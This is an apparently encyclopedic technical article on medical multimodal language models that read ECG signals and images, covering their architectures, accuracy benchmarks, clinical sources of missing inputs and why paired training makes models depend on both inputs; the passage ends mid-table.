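# Missing ECG signals, images and text in medical multimodal language models

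## ECG signals, ECG images and the language models that read them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to detect abnormal rhythms, heart attacks and faults in electrical conduction. Since 2024, several research groups have built multimodal language models that write reports on ECGs or answer questions about them. Multimodal models accept inputs other than text, and each type of input is called a modality. Some of these models take the same ECG in two forms, the *ECG signal* (a series of voltage measurements over time) and the *ECG image* (a picture of the plotted trace). A clinic may have only one of the two, and a model trained on both can then lose much of its accuracy and can also describe a trace it never received.

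### What a 12-lead ECG records

A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads. A lead is one view of the heart's electrical activity, which the machine calculates from the voltages between electrodes on the limbs and chest. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) cover the vertical plane of the body, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) cover the horizontal one. Groups of leads correspond to walls of the heart, so damage to one wall may show in only a few leads. In *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) built an image classifier around such groups (inferior, lateral, septal and anterior), with aVR on its own.

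A heartbeat appears on an ECG as a small P wave when the atria (the upper chambers) activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex when the ventricles (the lower chambers) activate, and a T wave when the ventricles recover. Most of an ECG report is based on the timing and shape of these waves.

| Feature | What it is | Usual adult finding | What a departure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Order and regularity of the beats | 60 to 100 beats a minute, a P wave before each QRS | Irregular beats without P waves: atrial fibrillation |
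| PR interval | Start of the P wave to start of the QRS | 120 to 200 ms | Longer: slow conduction from atria to ventricles |
| QRS duration | Start to end of the QRS | Under about 120 ms | Longer: a block in one of the ventricles' conduction branches |
| QT interval | Start of the QRS to end of the T wave | Under about 450 to 460 ms after correction for heart rate (QTc) | Longer: risk of a dangerous ventricular rhythm |
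| ST segment | Stretch between the QRS and the T wave | Level with the baseline | Raised: possibly a blocked coronary artery |

On a paper ECG, doctors measure these features against a grid. At the standard 25 mm per second and 10 mm per millivolt, a one-millimetre square stands for 40 ms and 0.1 mV, so the upper and lower limits of a normal PR interval are only two squares apart. In *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise require automated readers to base each conclusion on a quantity that someone can check.

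### The signal as an array, the image as a plot

An ECG signal is a table of voltages. A ten-second, twelve-lead recording sampled 500 times a second has 5,000 voltages per lead, or 60,000 in total. In *UniPACT*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed their model an array of this size. An ECG image stores three colour values per pixel instead of voltages, so a model has to work out voltage and time from the position of a line relative to the grid.

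The usual printout shows less than a third of the trace in the array. It arranges the leads in three rows of four, gives each lead 2.5 seconds, and adds a rhythm strip along the bottom, normally lead II for the full ten seconds. This layout shows 37.5 of the 120 lead-seconds in a ten-second, twelve-lead recording. The four columns normally follow one another in time, so an isolated extra beat in the sixth second appears only in three leads and the rhythm strip. Readers can still assess heart rate and rhythm well, but they can't compare one beat across all twelve leads.

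Converting the signal to an image also lowers its time resolution. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a ten-second trace gets at most 128 pixels per second, or about 8 ms per pixel, compared with 2 ms per sample in the signal.

Layouts vary, and in research the image often comes from software that plots a stored signal. Ahammad and colleagues plotted ten-second records in two columns of six leads. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, also plotted their training images from signals. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, treat signal and image as two renderings of one waveform, with a negligible difference in the diagnoses they can support. That is reasonable for a clean image that plots all ten seconds of every lead, but it looks optimistic for the common printout, which shows only about a third of the signal's trace.

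### From voltages to words

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. An ECG has to be converted into vectors of the same kind before it can be added to that sequence.

UniPACT, the model that Tang and colleagues built, goes through the steps in a simple order. An *encoder*, a network already trained on ECGs, turns the array of voltages into a list of feature vectors that capture the shape and timing of the trace. These vectors do not have the length or the meaning of word vectors, so a *projector*, in this case a small network of two layers, maps each one into the language model's own vector space. The output is a block of vectors that the language model can process as if they were words. The model then receives one joined sequence:

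$$H_{\text{input}} = [H'_{\text{ecg}},\; H_{\text{prompt}},\; H_{\text{question}}]$$

Here $H'_{\text{ecg}}$ is the ECG block after projection, $H_{\text{prompt}}$ holds the instructions and the patient's details, and $H_{\text{question}}$ holds the question, such as whether the patient will develop severe hypoxemia (too little oxygen in the blood). The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

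Training makes the correct answer more probable. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$, Tang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(y_i \mid H_{\text{input}}, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before the current one. Only the answer counts towards the loss. UniPACT's answers are a bare yes or no, but a report of several hundred words comes out of the same procedure.

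The ECG block can be very short compared with the data behind it. In *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a signal-input model from November, the encoder produces 99 vectors per lead, or 1,188 in all. A further stage compresses these to 111, so a complete ECG takes up about as much of the language model's input as a short paragraph.

Models process ECG images in the same way. PULSE, Liu and colleagues' model, uses LLaVA's general design, in which a projector connects an image encoder to a language model. The image block comes at the start of the conversation. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the projector and the language model on over a million examples.

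The review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which ECG encoders interpret the waveform and language models contribute medical knowledge and reasoning. If the ECG block is missing, the language model's input sequence is shorter, but the model still runs and produces a next word.

### ECG models by input

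The early models took either the ECG signal or the ECG image. *ECG-Chat* (2024) takes the signal, writes reports and holds a conversation about them. PULSE takes only the image, because a printed or digital picture may be the only form of the ECG available where resources are short.

Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025) then combined ECG signals and images in *GEM*. They argued that signal encoders capture changes over time but may overlook spatial patterns, while image encoders detect the overall structure but may miss fine timing. GEM joins a signal block, an image block and the question in a fixed order. ECG-R1 also takes a signal and an image, and gives each its own projector and its own marked place in the sequence.

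UniPACT pairs the ECG signal with text from the patient's record, so the missing input can be text. This text consists of thirteen values, such as age, weight and temperature, written out as sentences. LuminaECG, from Gao and colleagues, is an image model trained on ECG images in which software had coloured the P, QRS and T waves.

| Model | Date | ECG signal | ECG image | Patient-record text | Described by |
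|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-Chat | August 2024 | yes | no | no | *ECG-Chat* |
| PULSE | October 2024 | no | yes | no | Liu and colleagues |
| GEM | 2025 | yes | yes | no | Lan and colleagues |
| UniPACT | January 2026 | yes | no | yes | Tang and colleagues |
| ECG-R1 | 2026 | yes | yes | no | Jin and colleagues |
| LuminaECG | August 2026 | no | yes | no | Gao and colleagues |
| LEAP-LLM | November 2026 | yes | no | no | *LEAP-LLM* |

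All seven also take a written question or instruction.

### How well general chatbots read ECG images

The results so far are a reason for a clinic with only a printed ECG not to rely on a general chatbot to read it, even though these chatbots accept images. Jin and colleagues compared models on 2,381 ECGs, using another language model to grade the answers. For diagnosis accuracy, GPT-5.1-Instant scored 31.48 and Gemini 3 Pro, also released in late 2025, scored 13.40. PULSE scored 66.13, GEM 74.70 and ECG-R1 80.29.

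In June 2026, Ahammad and colleagues published results on an easier task, classifying ECGs as normal or abnormal. On 1,488 images, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a ROC-AUC of 0.51 to 0.53. This measure is the probability that a model rates a random abnormal ECG as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.2 flagged 83% of the abnormal ECGs when the images had a grid, but its precision implies that it flagged about 83% of all the ECGs. Small image networks trained for the task reached 0.92 to 0.94 on the same test set, so the images contained enough information to distinguish most abnormal ECGs from normal ones.

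In August 2026, Gao and colleagues tested newer models on ECGs from PTB-XL, a public German collection. The test set contained 2,569 urgent findings, such as atrial fibrillation and ST elevation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 9.6% of them, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%, compared with 50.8% for LuminaECG. The Claude, GPT and Qwen models mostly erred by hallucinating findings, at rates of 63% to 72%, while Gemini omitted 64% of the findings. The strongest general models' PR interval measurements were also off by about 24 to 26 ms on average, more than half a small square on ECG paper.

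Those invented findings appeared even though the ECG was supplied. A false finding in a report written without the signal or the image is therefore weak evidence that the missing input caused the error, unless the same model does better when it has all its inputs.

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues report that ECG-R1 recovered only 1.1% of urgent findings on MIMIC-IV-ECG, the hospital database on which its training reports were based, whereas its developers measured a diagnosis accuracy of 80.29. Differences in prompts, inputs and scoring rules probably account for much of that gap.

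Smaller clinical studies report better results, some of which overstate the chatbots' ability. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, from 2026, covers nine questions on each of 70 ECG images. ChatGPT-5 answered 78.3% correctly, but always giving the most common answer would score 79%. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* reported accuracy of 52.3% to 64.9% for five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 13 ECGs. They did best on QRS duration and worst on the ST segment and T wave, where accuracy was 20.0% to 41.5%.

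The comparison with doctors is closer. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, from August 2026, used 36 ECGs, 24 of them from patients with an acutely blocked coronary artery. ChatGPT 5.2 found 13 of the 24, Gemini 3 Pro found 14, and five emergency specialists, deciding by majority vote, found 16. A dedicated ECG network found 23 but also raised four false alarms among the other 12 patients, while ChatGPT and the specialists' majority vote raised one each.

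All these scores predate the models of autumn 2026, and no ECG-image results for that generation seem to have appeared by early December. In November, *CHD-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon on heart scans and found that general models can now classify congenital heart disease by working through the images interactively. The ECG scores of spring and summer may therefore understate what current chatbots can do. ECG research is slow to catch up with new models. *LEAP-LLM*, also from November, still includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, among its comparison models.

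### What counts as a missing modality

A *missing modality* is a type of input that a model is designed to accept but that is entirely absent for a case. Whether an input counts as missing depends on the model, so an ECG signal can be missing for GEM but not for PULSE, which never takes signals as input.

Noise makes an input harder to read but does not remove it. A wrinkled, tilted printout is still an ECG image, so Liu and colleagues added creases, wrinkles and rotation to PULSE's training images. A gap in the recording removes some seconds of the signal and leaves the rest, as when an electrode briefly loses contact.

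A lost lead removes one of the array's twelve traces, but the ECG image as a whole is still there. If the missing lead is a limb lead, no information may be lost. Lead III, for example, can be calculated by subtracting lead I from lead II. A chest lead cannot be recovered this way. Some models can work around missing leads. The classifier from Ahammad and colleagues uses a row of ones and zeros to mark which lead groups are available, and it excludes the absent groups from its calculation.

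Likewise, text is a missing modality only when the whole record is gone. Removing temperature and pulse from UniPACT's prompt while leaving age and weight makes the record less complete, but the text modality is still present.

A program may fill an empty slot with a placeholder, either zeros or a blank picture, so that it can run. The encoder and projector then produce a block of vectors as usual, and the language model receives a sequence of the normal length. The modality is still missing, because nothing in that block comes from the patient.

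## How an ECG input goes missing in practice

Whether an ECG reaches a model as a signal, an image or both depends mostly on the device that recorded it and how the hospital stores it. Models such as GEM and ECG-R1 need both to work as designed. A clinic that keeps its ECGs on paper has only the image, while software connected directly to an ECG machine has only the signal. In either case, the patient's notes may be missing or may arrive after the model has had to answer.

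### Image only: paper, PDFs and photographs

*ECG-image-database* (Reyna, Weigle and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians record over three million ECGs a day. It estimates that billions of ECGs are stored digitally and a comparable number on paper, microfilm and scans, though no one seems to have counted how many exist only on paper. Digital storage is replacing paper, but much more slowly in low-income regions. Printouts remain common in rich countries too, and doctors there often share photographs of them to get a colleague's opinion.

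Staff usually scan or photograph a paper ECG and upload the image to the patient's electronic record, as Bodagh explained in *Artificial Intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram analysis* (2024). The voltages remain only in the ECG machine, if the machine saved them. Many hospitals still relied on scanned paper in January 2026, according to *Digitizing paper ECGs at scale*. *A comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches* (2024) reports that many clinics worldwide have no digital ECG infrastructure and keep only paper or PDFs. PULSE can read these ECGs, ECG-Chat cannot, and GEM and ECG-R1 must work with only one of their two inputs.

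The signal can also go missing when the ECG machine is fully digital. Many manufacturers use their own file formats, so printing the ECG or saving it as a PDF is often the only way to move it to another system. Shie, Huang and colleagues (2026) call PDF the predominant medium for storing and exchanging ECGs in *Direct Reconstruction of High-Fidelity Electrocardiogram Signals From Vector-Based PDF Files*.

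Some of these PDFs contain only a scanned picture, but others contain drawing commands with the coordinates of every point on the trace. Software can convert those coordinates back into voltages. Shie and colleagues did this for files in the common printout layout from one hospital's GE system, with an average error below 0.001 mV. This method recovers only the seconds of signal that the PDF plots, and it doesn't work on a scan of the printed PDF, which no longer contains the coordinates.

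Hospitals can avoid some of this by connecting their machines to the patient record. Barts Health, a group of London hospitals, reports in *Digital heart tests help service go greener* that it bought 70 WiFi-enabled ECG machines to do this. Rathod's *Implementing digital ECGs at Barts Health* describes the problem they were meant to solve. A patient with chest pain arrives by ambulance, and the staff can't find the earlier ECGs because the printouts are in a paper archive or were never filed. The signal and the image of the old ECG are then both missing, although the new ECG is available.

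### Signal only: monitors, wearables and archives

Bedside monitors produce continuous waveforms, so a program that reads them directly receives voltages but no image. Smartwatches and handheld recorders also measure voltages, but usually from a single lead. El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026) note in *From wrist to heart* that many of the advances in automated reading came from conventional 12-lead recordings. Given a single-lead recording from one of these devices, a model built for twelve leads and an image would lack the image and eleven of the leads.

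A hospital may receive a wearable ECG only as an image, even though the manufacturer's software holds the signal. According to the *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement*, manufacturers generally store these ECGs in their own formats and export them to hospital records as PDFs. Many devices can also send the numerical data through a data interface.

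Research archives mostly store ECGs as signals. PTB-XL contains 21,799 ten-second recordings as voltages, so Reyna and colleagues had to make images from them. They plotted 1,977 ECGs from PTB-XL and a US hospital, printed them, damaged some of the printouts and photographed the results. Only 266 of the ECGs in their database come from printouts a hospital made during routine care.

| Source of the ECG | ECG signal | ECG image |
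|---|---|---|
| Paper printout, scanned or photographed | Missing | Present |
| PDF containing a scanned picture | Missing | Present |
| PDF containing drawing commands | Recoverable for the plotted seconds | Present |
| Wearable, exported as a PDF | Missing or recoverable, depending on the PDF | Present, usually one lead |
| Wearable, through a data interface | Present, usually one lead | Missing until software plots it |
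| Bedside monitor | Present | Missing until software plots it |
| Waveform archive | Present | Missing until software plots it |

Researchers who train on an archive can always supply both the signal and the image, because software can plot a missing image from the signal, but a clinic with a paper ECG has only the image.

### Clinical text that is absent or late

Some text also doesn't reach models because it exists only on paper. BMJ Group's *NHS still reliant on paper notes and drug charts despite electronic upgrades* reports a 2023 survey of NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals. Of the 182 trusts that answered, 25% had fully electronic patient notes, 4% used only paper and 71% used both. In a trust that uses both, a model may receive part of a patient's history with no indication that the rest is on paper.

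Text can also arrive too late to use. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) tried to predict deaths from information available in the first six hours of an intensive care stay. They used MIMIC-IV, a large public database from a Boston hospital, which has only two kinds of free text: discharge summaries and radiology reports. Of 94,458 stays, 1,211 had a discharge summary dated within the first six hours, but staff filed 98.6% of those summaries later. Mortality in this group was 34.85%, compared with 12.02% overall, so a model trained on the summaries would have learned from text that was not yet available and was linked to the outcome. The team used only the radiology reports that staff had filed within the six hours, which covered 19.6% of the patients in the study.

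About 11% of the bedside observations and 10% of the laboratory results dated within the six hours also reached the record only after that period had ended. An evaluation that uses the date of a test instead of the time its result was filed will underestimate how often inputs are missing.

Some inputs are still missing at discharge. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) looked back at MIMIC-IV patients from the point of discharge and found that 35.15% had no discharge summary that met the study's rules.

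### How often the inputs coincide

*MedM2T* (Kuo and Tseng, 2025) is not a language model, but it uses ECGs along with laboratory results, vital signs and admission details to predict death in hospital. Of the 40,167 first intensive care admissions in its MIMIC-IV cohort, 53.3% had no ECG available for the prediction.

The model's ROC-AUC was 0.868 on all patients and 0.876 on the 18,750 with an ECG. Kuo and Tseng take the small difference as a sign that the model is resilient to missing inputs. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the two groups contain different patients and the ECG added little to the model's performance. A version without any ECG input reached 0.862, so a missing ECG could lower performance only slightly on average. Laboratory results alone reached 0.830 and the ECG alone 0.710. The effect of a missing ECG also depends on the task, even within one model design.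 When the task was to predict admissions for heart disease, removing the ECG worsened the heart failure predictions more than removing any other input.

ECGs and echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) coincide less often than their presence in the same patient's record suggests. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) study how heart models fail when an input is missing. They looked for pairs of the two tests in MIMIC-IV, starting with 7,243 echocardiogram studies.

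| Requirement, each added to the one above | Echocardiogram studies left |
|---|---|
| A usable measurement of how well the heart pumps | 6,916 |
| An ECG from the same patient at any time | 6,324 |
| An ECG within 24 hours of the echocardiogram | 1,678 |
| Both within a hospital admission | 1,208 |

The 24-hour limit alone removed almost three quarters of the pairs. A longer limit would keep more of them, but the heart's condition may change between tests taken weeks apart.

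The time window matters just as much for ECGs in intensive care. Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested their model on 9,806 stays, of which only 2,130 (22%) had an ECG in the first six hours. Kuo and Tseng used a longer window, and 47% of their cohort from the same database had an ECG. The window probably explains most of the difference, although Kuo and Tseng also excluded stays of under 24 hours. Of the 9,806 stays, 1,904 had a radiology report and 783 (8%) had both a report and an ECG.

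All these counts concern an ECG and some other part of the record. There seems to be no published count of how often a hospital can supply both the signal and the image of the same ECG, the figure that matters most for GEM and ECG-R1.

### Why absence is seldom random

Doctors order tests for a reason, so patients who have a test differ from those who do not. In the data from Ismukhamedova and colleagues, 783 of the 9,806 stays had both an ECG and a radiology report, almost twice the number expected if the two were independent (about 414). Stays with one were therefore more likely to have the other.

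Liang and colleagues also found that 20.7% of patients with all four of the study's inputs (structured records, chest X-rays, discharge summaries and radiology reports) returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others. Doctors document and investigate complicated cases more thoroughly, which would explain the gap. However, some inputs were missing only because a linked dataset did not cover the patient.

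However, a missing test is not a reliable sign of good health. In the intensive care study, 30-day mortality was 9.2% among patients with an early ECG and 11.0% among those without one. Many of the ECGs may have come from patients recovering from planned heart procedures, who tend to do well.

A model can pick up these patterns even when its designers only meant to fill in missing values. Ismukhamedova and colleagues gave their model 100 columns for common statements that ECG machines print, such as "sinus rhythm", each set to one if the statement appeared and zero if it did not. Patients without an ECG in the first six hours got zeros in all 100 columns. Most ECGs carry at least one of these statements, so a full row of zeros also identified the patients without an ECG.

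The model also had a separate yes-or-no marker for ECG availability. Among 1,827 inputs ranked by their influence on the prediction, this marker came 16th, while the highest-ranked item from the ECG itself, "sinus rhythm", came 106th. Together, the ECG columns still had about three times the marker's influence. Because these columns change whenever the marker changes, the ranking cannot fully separate the influence of what the ECG showed from the influence of the fact that someone took it.

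The same study has stronger evidence that doesn't involve ECGs. A simple model given only the number of times staff had measured each quantity predicted 30-day deaths with a ROC-AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.731 for SOFA, a standard severity score based on the results of the measurements. Such predictions depend on local measurement habits, so they may fail in a hospital where every new patient gets an ECG.

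### Absence that the software does not notice

Software can respond to a missing input only if it detects the absence. An empty field or an availability marker makes the absence explicit, but a failed transfer often leaves neither.

Laj, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) give a rare figure for such failures in *Digitizing ECG Rhythm Strips*. Their Canadian hospital began sending rhythm strips (short ECG traces) to patient records electronically in August 2024. During the rollout, successful transmissions rose from 30% to 98% of an estimated 420 strips a day. Even at 98%, about eight strips a day do not arrive. Staff may never have sent some of these, since the hospital treats the figure as a measure of staff compliance.

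A program that reads the record can't distinguish a lost strip from an ECG that no one ordered. A model that has learned to associate missing ECGs with a certain kind of patient will then draw the wrong conclusion from a technical fault. A language model can also report findings from an ECG that failed to upload.

Wrong timestamps have a similar effect. Bui and colleagues mention known errors in the clocks of ECG machines. These errors can place a recording outside the 24-hour window, so software treats it as missing even though it is in the database.

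Individual measurements can be missing without anyone noticing, even when the ECG is present. In MIMIC-IV's table of ECG measurements, the machines recorded failures as numbers instead of blanks, using 29,999 when they detected no P wave and 32,767 or 65,535 for other failures. A program that isn't written to handle these codes will treat them as real values. Ismukhamedova and colleagues removed the codes but kept a marker for undetected P waves, because a missing P wave can be a sign of atrial fibrillation. Undetected P waves occurred in 25.8% of records.

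The way software fills in missing values can harm a model's predictions more than the missing values themselves. Replacing a missing heart rate with zero gives the model an extreme value, whereas using the average from the training data gives it a typical one. Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested the effect of using different filling rules in training and use. They applied their model to 138,868 stays from other US hospitals, where only 18.4% of its input columns could be filled with real data. The ROC-AUC was 0.727 when the rules matched and 0.594 when they didn't. With mismatched rules, the model's average predicted risk of death was about 42%, although only 9.2% of the patients died.

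## Why a model trained on two inputs comes to need both

A mismatch between training and use can also harm a model that takes an ECG signal and an ECG image together. GEM was trained only on cases with both inputs, so its training did not cover cases where a clinic has only one. Even when the available input contains nearly all the evidence for a diagnosis, the model can fail to use it.

### How GEM combines the two inputs

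GEM starts with two encoders that other groups had already trained. The signal encoder, ECG-CoCa, comes from ECG-Chat. Its training matched ECGs with their written reports, so that the vectors of an ECG lie close to those of its own report. The image encoder is CLIP, a general network for pictures and captions, in the version that LLaVA uses. For a signal $x_{ts}$ and an image $x_{img}$, the encoders produce

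$$e_{ts} = E_{ts}(x_{ts}) \in \mathbb{R}^{n_s \times d_s}, \qquad e_{img} = E_{img}(x_{img}) \in \mathbb{R}^{n_m \times d_m}.$$

The signal becomes $n_s$ vectors of length $d_s$, and the image becomes $n_m$ vectors of length $d_m$. A small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then converts the signal vectors to the length of the image vectors:

$$\hat{e}_{ts} = \mathrm{MLP}_{ts}(e_{ts}) \in \mathbb{R}^{n_s \times d_m}.$$

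A single projector maps both sets of vectors into the language model's own space:

$$h_{ts} = \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{e}_{ts}), \qquad h_{img} = \mathrm{MLP}(e_{img}).$$

The MLP has the same weights in both equations, so the signal and the image share it. GEM then joins the two blocks and the question $x_q$, always in this order:

$$\mathbf{x} = [\,h_{ts},\; h_{img},\; \mathrm{Embed}(x_q)\,].$$

The training loss has the same form as UniPACT's, with $\mathbf{x}$ as the input.

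Lan and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and trained the two small networks and the language model together, in one pass over the data. GEM skips the earlier stage, used in many multimodal models, in which only the projector learns, from short image captions. The training data consisted of the 1,156,110 conversations used to train PULSE and 30,000 new ones. GPT-4o wrote the new answers from measurements that software had taken from the signals. Other software drew the images from the same signals, so every training case could include both inputs.

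### Separate projectors and input markers

Jin and colleagues object that GEM puts the signal vectors in the slot reserved for the image, which assumes that both inputs are always present. They also object that its shared projector has to convert two very different kinds of vector with one set of weights, which limits how well it can fit either.

Their model, ECG-R1, uses the same signal encoder as GEM but has two independent projectors:

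$$z^{T} = \mathrm{Proj}_T(\mathrm{Encoder}_T(x^{T})), \qquad z^{I} = \mathrm{Proj}_I(\mathrm{Encoder}_I(x^{I})),$$

where $T$ stands for the signal (the time series) and $I$ for the image. The prompt contains one marker for the signal and another for the image, and each block of vectors goes in at its own marker. Without the signal marker, the program doesn't encode a signal at all, and the rest of the prompt keeps its normal form.

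This makes an input easy to leave out, but it does not prepare the model to work without it. Jin and colleagues also trained a version of ECG-R1 without removing any inputs. Its diagnosis accuracy fell from 81.99 with both inputs to 36.77 with the signal alone, a relative drop of 55%. The same design reached 77.91 on the signal alone after training with inputs removed at random, so the signal itself was not the main limit.

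GEM, which has a shared projector, lost at most 28% of its accuracy when Jin and colleagues removed the image. The comparison shows that separate projectors are not enough to keep a model from needing both inputs. It doesn't show that they increase this dependence, because the two models also differ in their language models and training data.

HeartcareGPT is a third design, which Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heartcare Suite*, first described. It turns the signal into tokens from a fixed list, much as a language model does with text. An encoder called Beat cuts the signal into short patches and compresses them into a set of vectors. It replaces each vector $h$ with the nearest entry in one codebook (a learned list of standard vectors), then approximates the remainder with an entry from a second codebook:

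$$\hat{h} = c_1 + c_2, \qquad c_1 = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}_1} \lVert h - c \rVert_2, \qquad c_2 = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}_2} \lVert h - c_1 - c \rVert_2.$$

The first codebook is meant for rhythm and overall shape, and the second is meant for finer abnormalities. A later paper, *HeartcareGPT*, describes separate projectors for signals and images. It also describes a special marker at the start of each signal, image and text block, so the markers at least show when a sequence contains only a signal block.

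HeartcareGPT is trained in three stages. Beat learns from the PTB-XL signals, then the two projectors learn from paired signals and images, and finally the whole model learns from a large set of questions and answers. These questions come from PTB-XL and 12,170 hospital ECG reports in PDF form, and are divided into a signal set, an image set and a set of comparisons between ECGs. The training therefore probably included many cases with only one input, which may protect HeartcareGPT more than its markers do when an input is missing.

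### What training on pairs leaves undetermined

Training on complete pairs minimises the average loss when the model has both the signal $S$ and the picture $P$:

$$R_{\text{both}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid S, P)\big].$$

A clinic with only the signal needs a low value of a different quantity:

$$R_{\text{signal}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid S)\big].$$

Training does not use this second loss. Two sets of weights $\theta$ can have the same $R_{\text{both}}$ and very different values of $R_{\text{signal}}$, and nothing in the procedure favours the set with the lower $R_{\text{signal}}$. Jin and colleagues make the same argument about GEM's fixed input order, that minimising the loss for one arrangement of the inputs does not guarantee a low loss for any other.

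This can happen even when each input contains the whole answer. Suppose the correct output is a number $x$. The signal supplies $s = x$ and the picture supplies the same number on a larger scale, $p = cx$. A simple model outputs $as + bp$, which is correct whenever $a + cb = 1$. One solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a model with these weights would lose nothing without the picture. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds a different solution if both weights start at zero:

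$$a = \frac{1}{1 + c^2}, \qquad b = \frac{c}{1 + c^2}.$$

Removing the picture halves the output when $c = 1$ and cuts it to a tenth of its correct value when $c = 3$, even though the signal alone determines $x$ exactly. Training stops changing the weights once the combined output is right, so the model does not have to learn to produce the right output from either input alone. A language model is far more complicated, but training it on pairs does not require it to learn to work from a single input either.

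Removing an input also changes the sequence itself. In all of GEM's training, the image vectors stood between the signal and the question. Without them, the question follows the signal directly. Each attention layer in a language model averages over the earlier vectors, with weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(u_j)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k)},$$

where $u_j$ is the relevance score of vector $j$. Taking the image vectors out of the sum raises every other weight. If the image vectors had held 80% of the weight in some layer, the remaining weights would grow fivefold, and the next layer would receive an average unlike those it met in training. A blank picture would keep the sequence at its usual length, but would fill it with vectors that no training case contained.

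Language models handle sequences of many lengths, so a model won't necessarily fail just because a missing signal or image shortens its input. GEM kept at least 72% of its diagnosis accuracy without the image, which suggests that it depends only partly on the image.

### How far the signal and the image overlap

A model trained on two inputs can lose accuracy for two reasons when one is missing. *Information loss* is the drop caused by losing the evidence in that input. Researchers can estimate it with a *single-input baseline*, a model trained from the start on only the remaining input. The rest of the drop is *dependence loss*, which occurs because the model learned to rely on having both inputs.

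Lan and colleagues trained a baseline on the signal alone and compared it with a model trained on both signal and image, using five public ECG collections. AUC is the ROC-AUC multiplied by 100.

| Test collection | Measure | Signal only | Signal and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | AUC | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| CODE-15% | AUC | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| CPSC 2018 | AUC | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| CSN | Accuracy | 91.6 | 90.1 |
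| G12EC | Accuracy | 81.4 | 81.1 |

The signal-only model did better on three of the five collections. The differences are at most 1.9 points and go in both directions, and the comparison gives no estimate of the variation between training runs. A large benefit from the image therefore looks unlikely, at least for this task. This makes it hard to support Lan and colleagues' view that the results show a critical role for multimodal inputs, which they base partly on the combined model beating PULSE on PTB-XL and CODE-15%.

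However, the task is to detect abnormalities, while the 28% fall that Jin and colleagues measured concerns diagnoses in written interpretations. Dividing that fall exactly would require a signal-only baseline for the interpretation task.

The comparison also lacks an image-only model. PULSE is the nearest substitute, with an AUC of 82.4 on PTB-XL and 76.9 on CPSC 2018, but an accuracy of only 85.2 on CSN. Its developers trained it separately, so its low CSN accuracy may have little to do with what an image can show.

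There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from the image. Software drew GEM's training images from the signals, adding only choices of layout and appearance that have nothing to do with the patient. Such an image can't contain any information about the diagnosis $Y$ that the signal lacks. In the notation of information theory, where $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information,

$$\mathrm{MI}(Y; S, P) = \mathrm{MI}(Y; S).$$

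A model that interpreted the full signal perfectly would lose nothing without the image. The image can still help a real model, because the image encoder, CLIP, may pick out a pattern that the signal encoder, ECG-CoCa, misses. Better training on signals could remove this weakness in ECG-CoCa.

A model that loses the ECG signal and keeps only the printout loses evidence, because the common printout shows less than a third of the trace. Real printouts may include the machine's measurements or a doctor's notes, which the signal alone does not contain. Jin and colleagues exclude such annotations when they treat signal and image as equivalent.

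In *Signal, Image, or Symbolic*, Han, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared the forms of input more systematically. They trained each model on only one form, either ECG signals, images plotted from those signals, or a symbolic version. To make the symbolic version, they rounded the voltages to 26 levels, wrote these as letters, and merged frequent strings of letters into single tokens. The main comparison used five measures of text quality on each of four datasets. Of these 20 comparisons, the symbolic model won nine by a statistically significant margin, a signal model won four, and image models won two.

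Signal and image inputs gave similar results throughout. The next table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, using the best signal encoder and the best image encoder in each case.

| Test | Language model | Signal | Image | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-Chat's instruction data | Llama 3.2 1B | 9.21 | 9.52 | 11.09 |
| ECG-Chat's instruction data | Gemma 2B | 7.89 | 7.52 | 10.56 |
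| ECG-Chat's instruction data | Qwen 1.5B | 6.89 | 7.03 | 9.45 |
| PULSE's benchmark, without training on it | Llama 3.2 1B | 16.08 | 16.57 | 17.08 |

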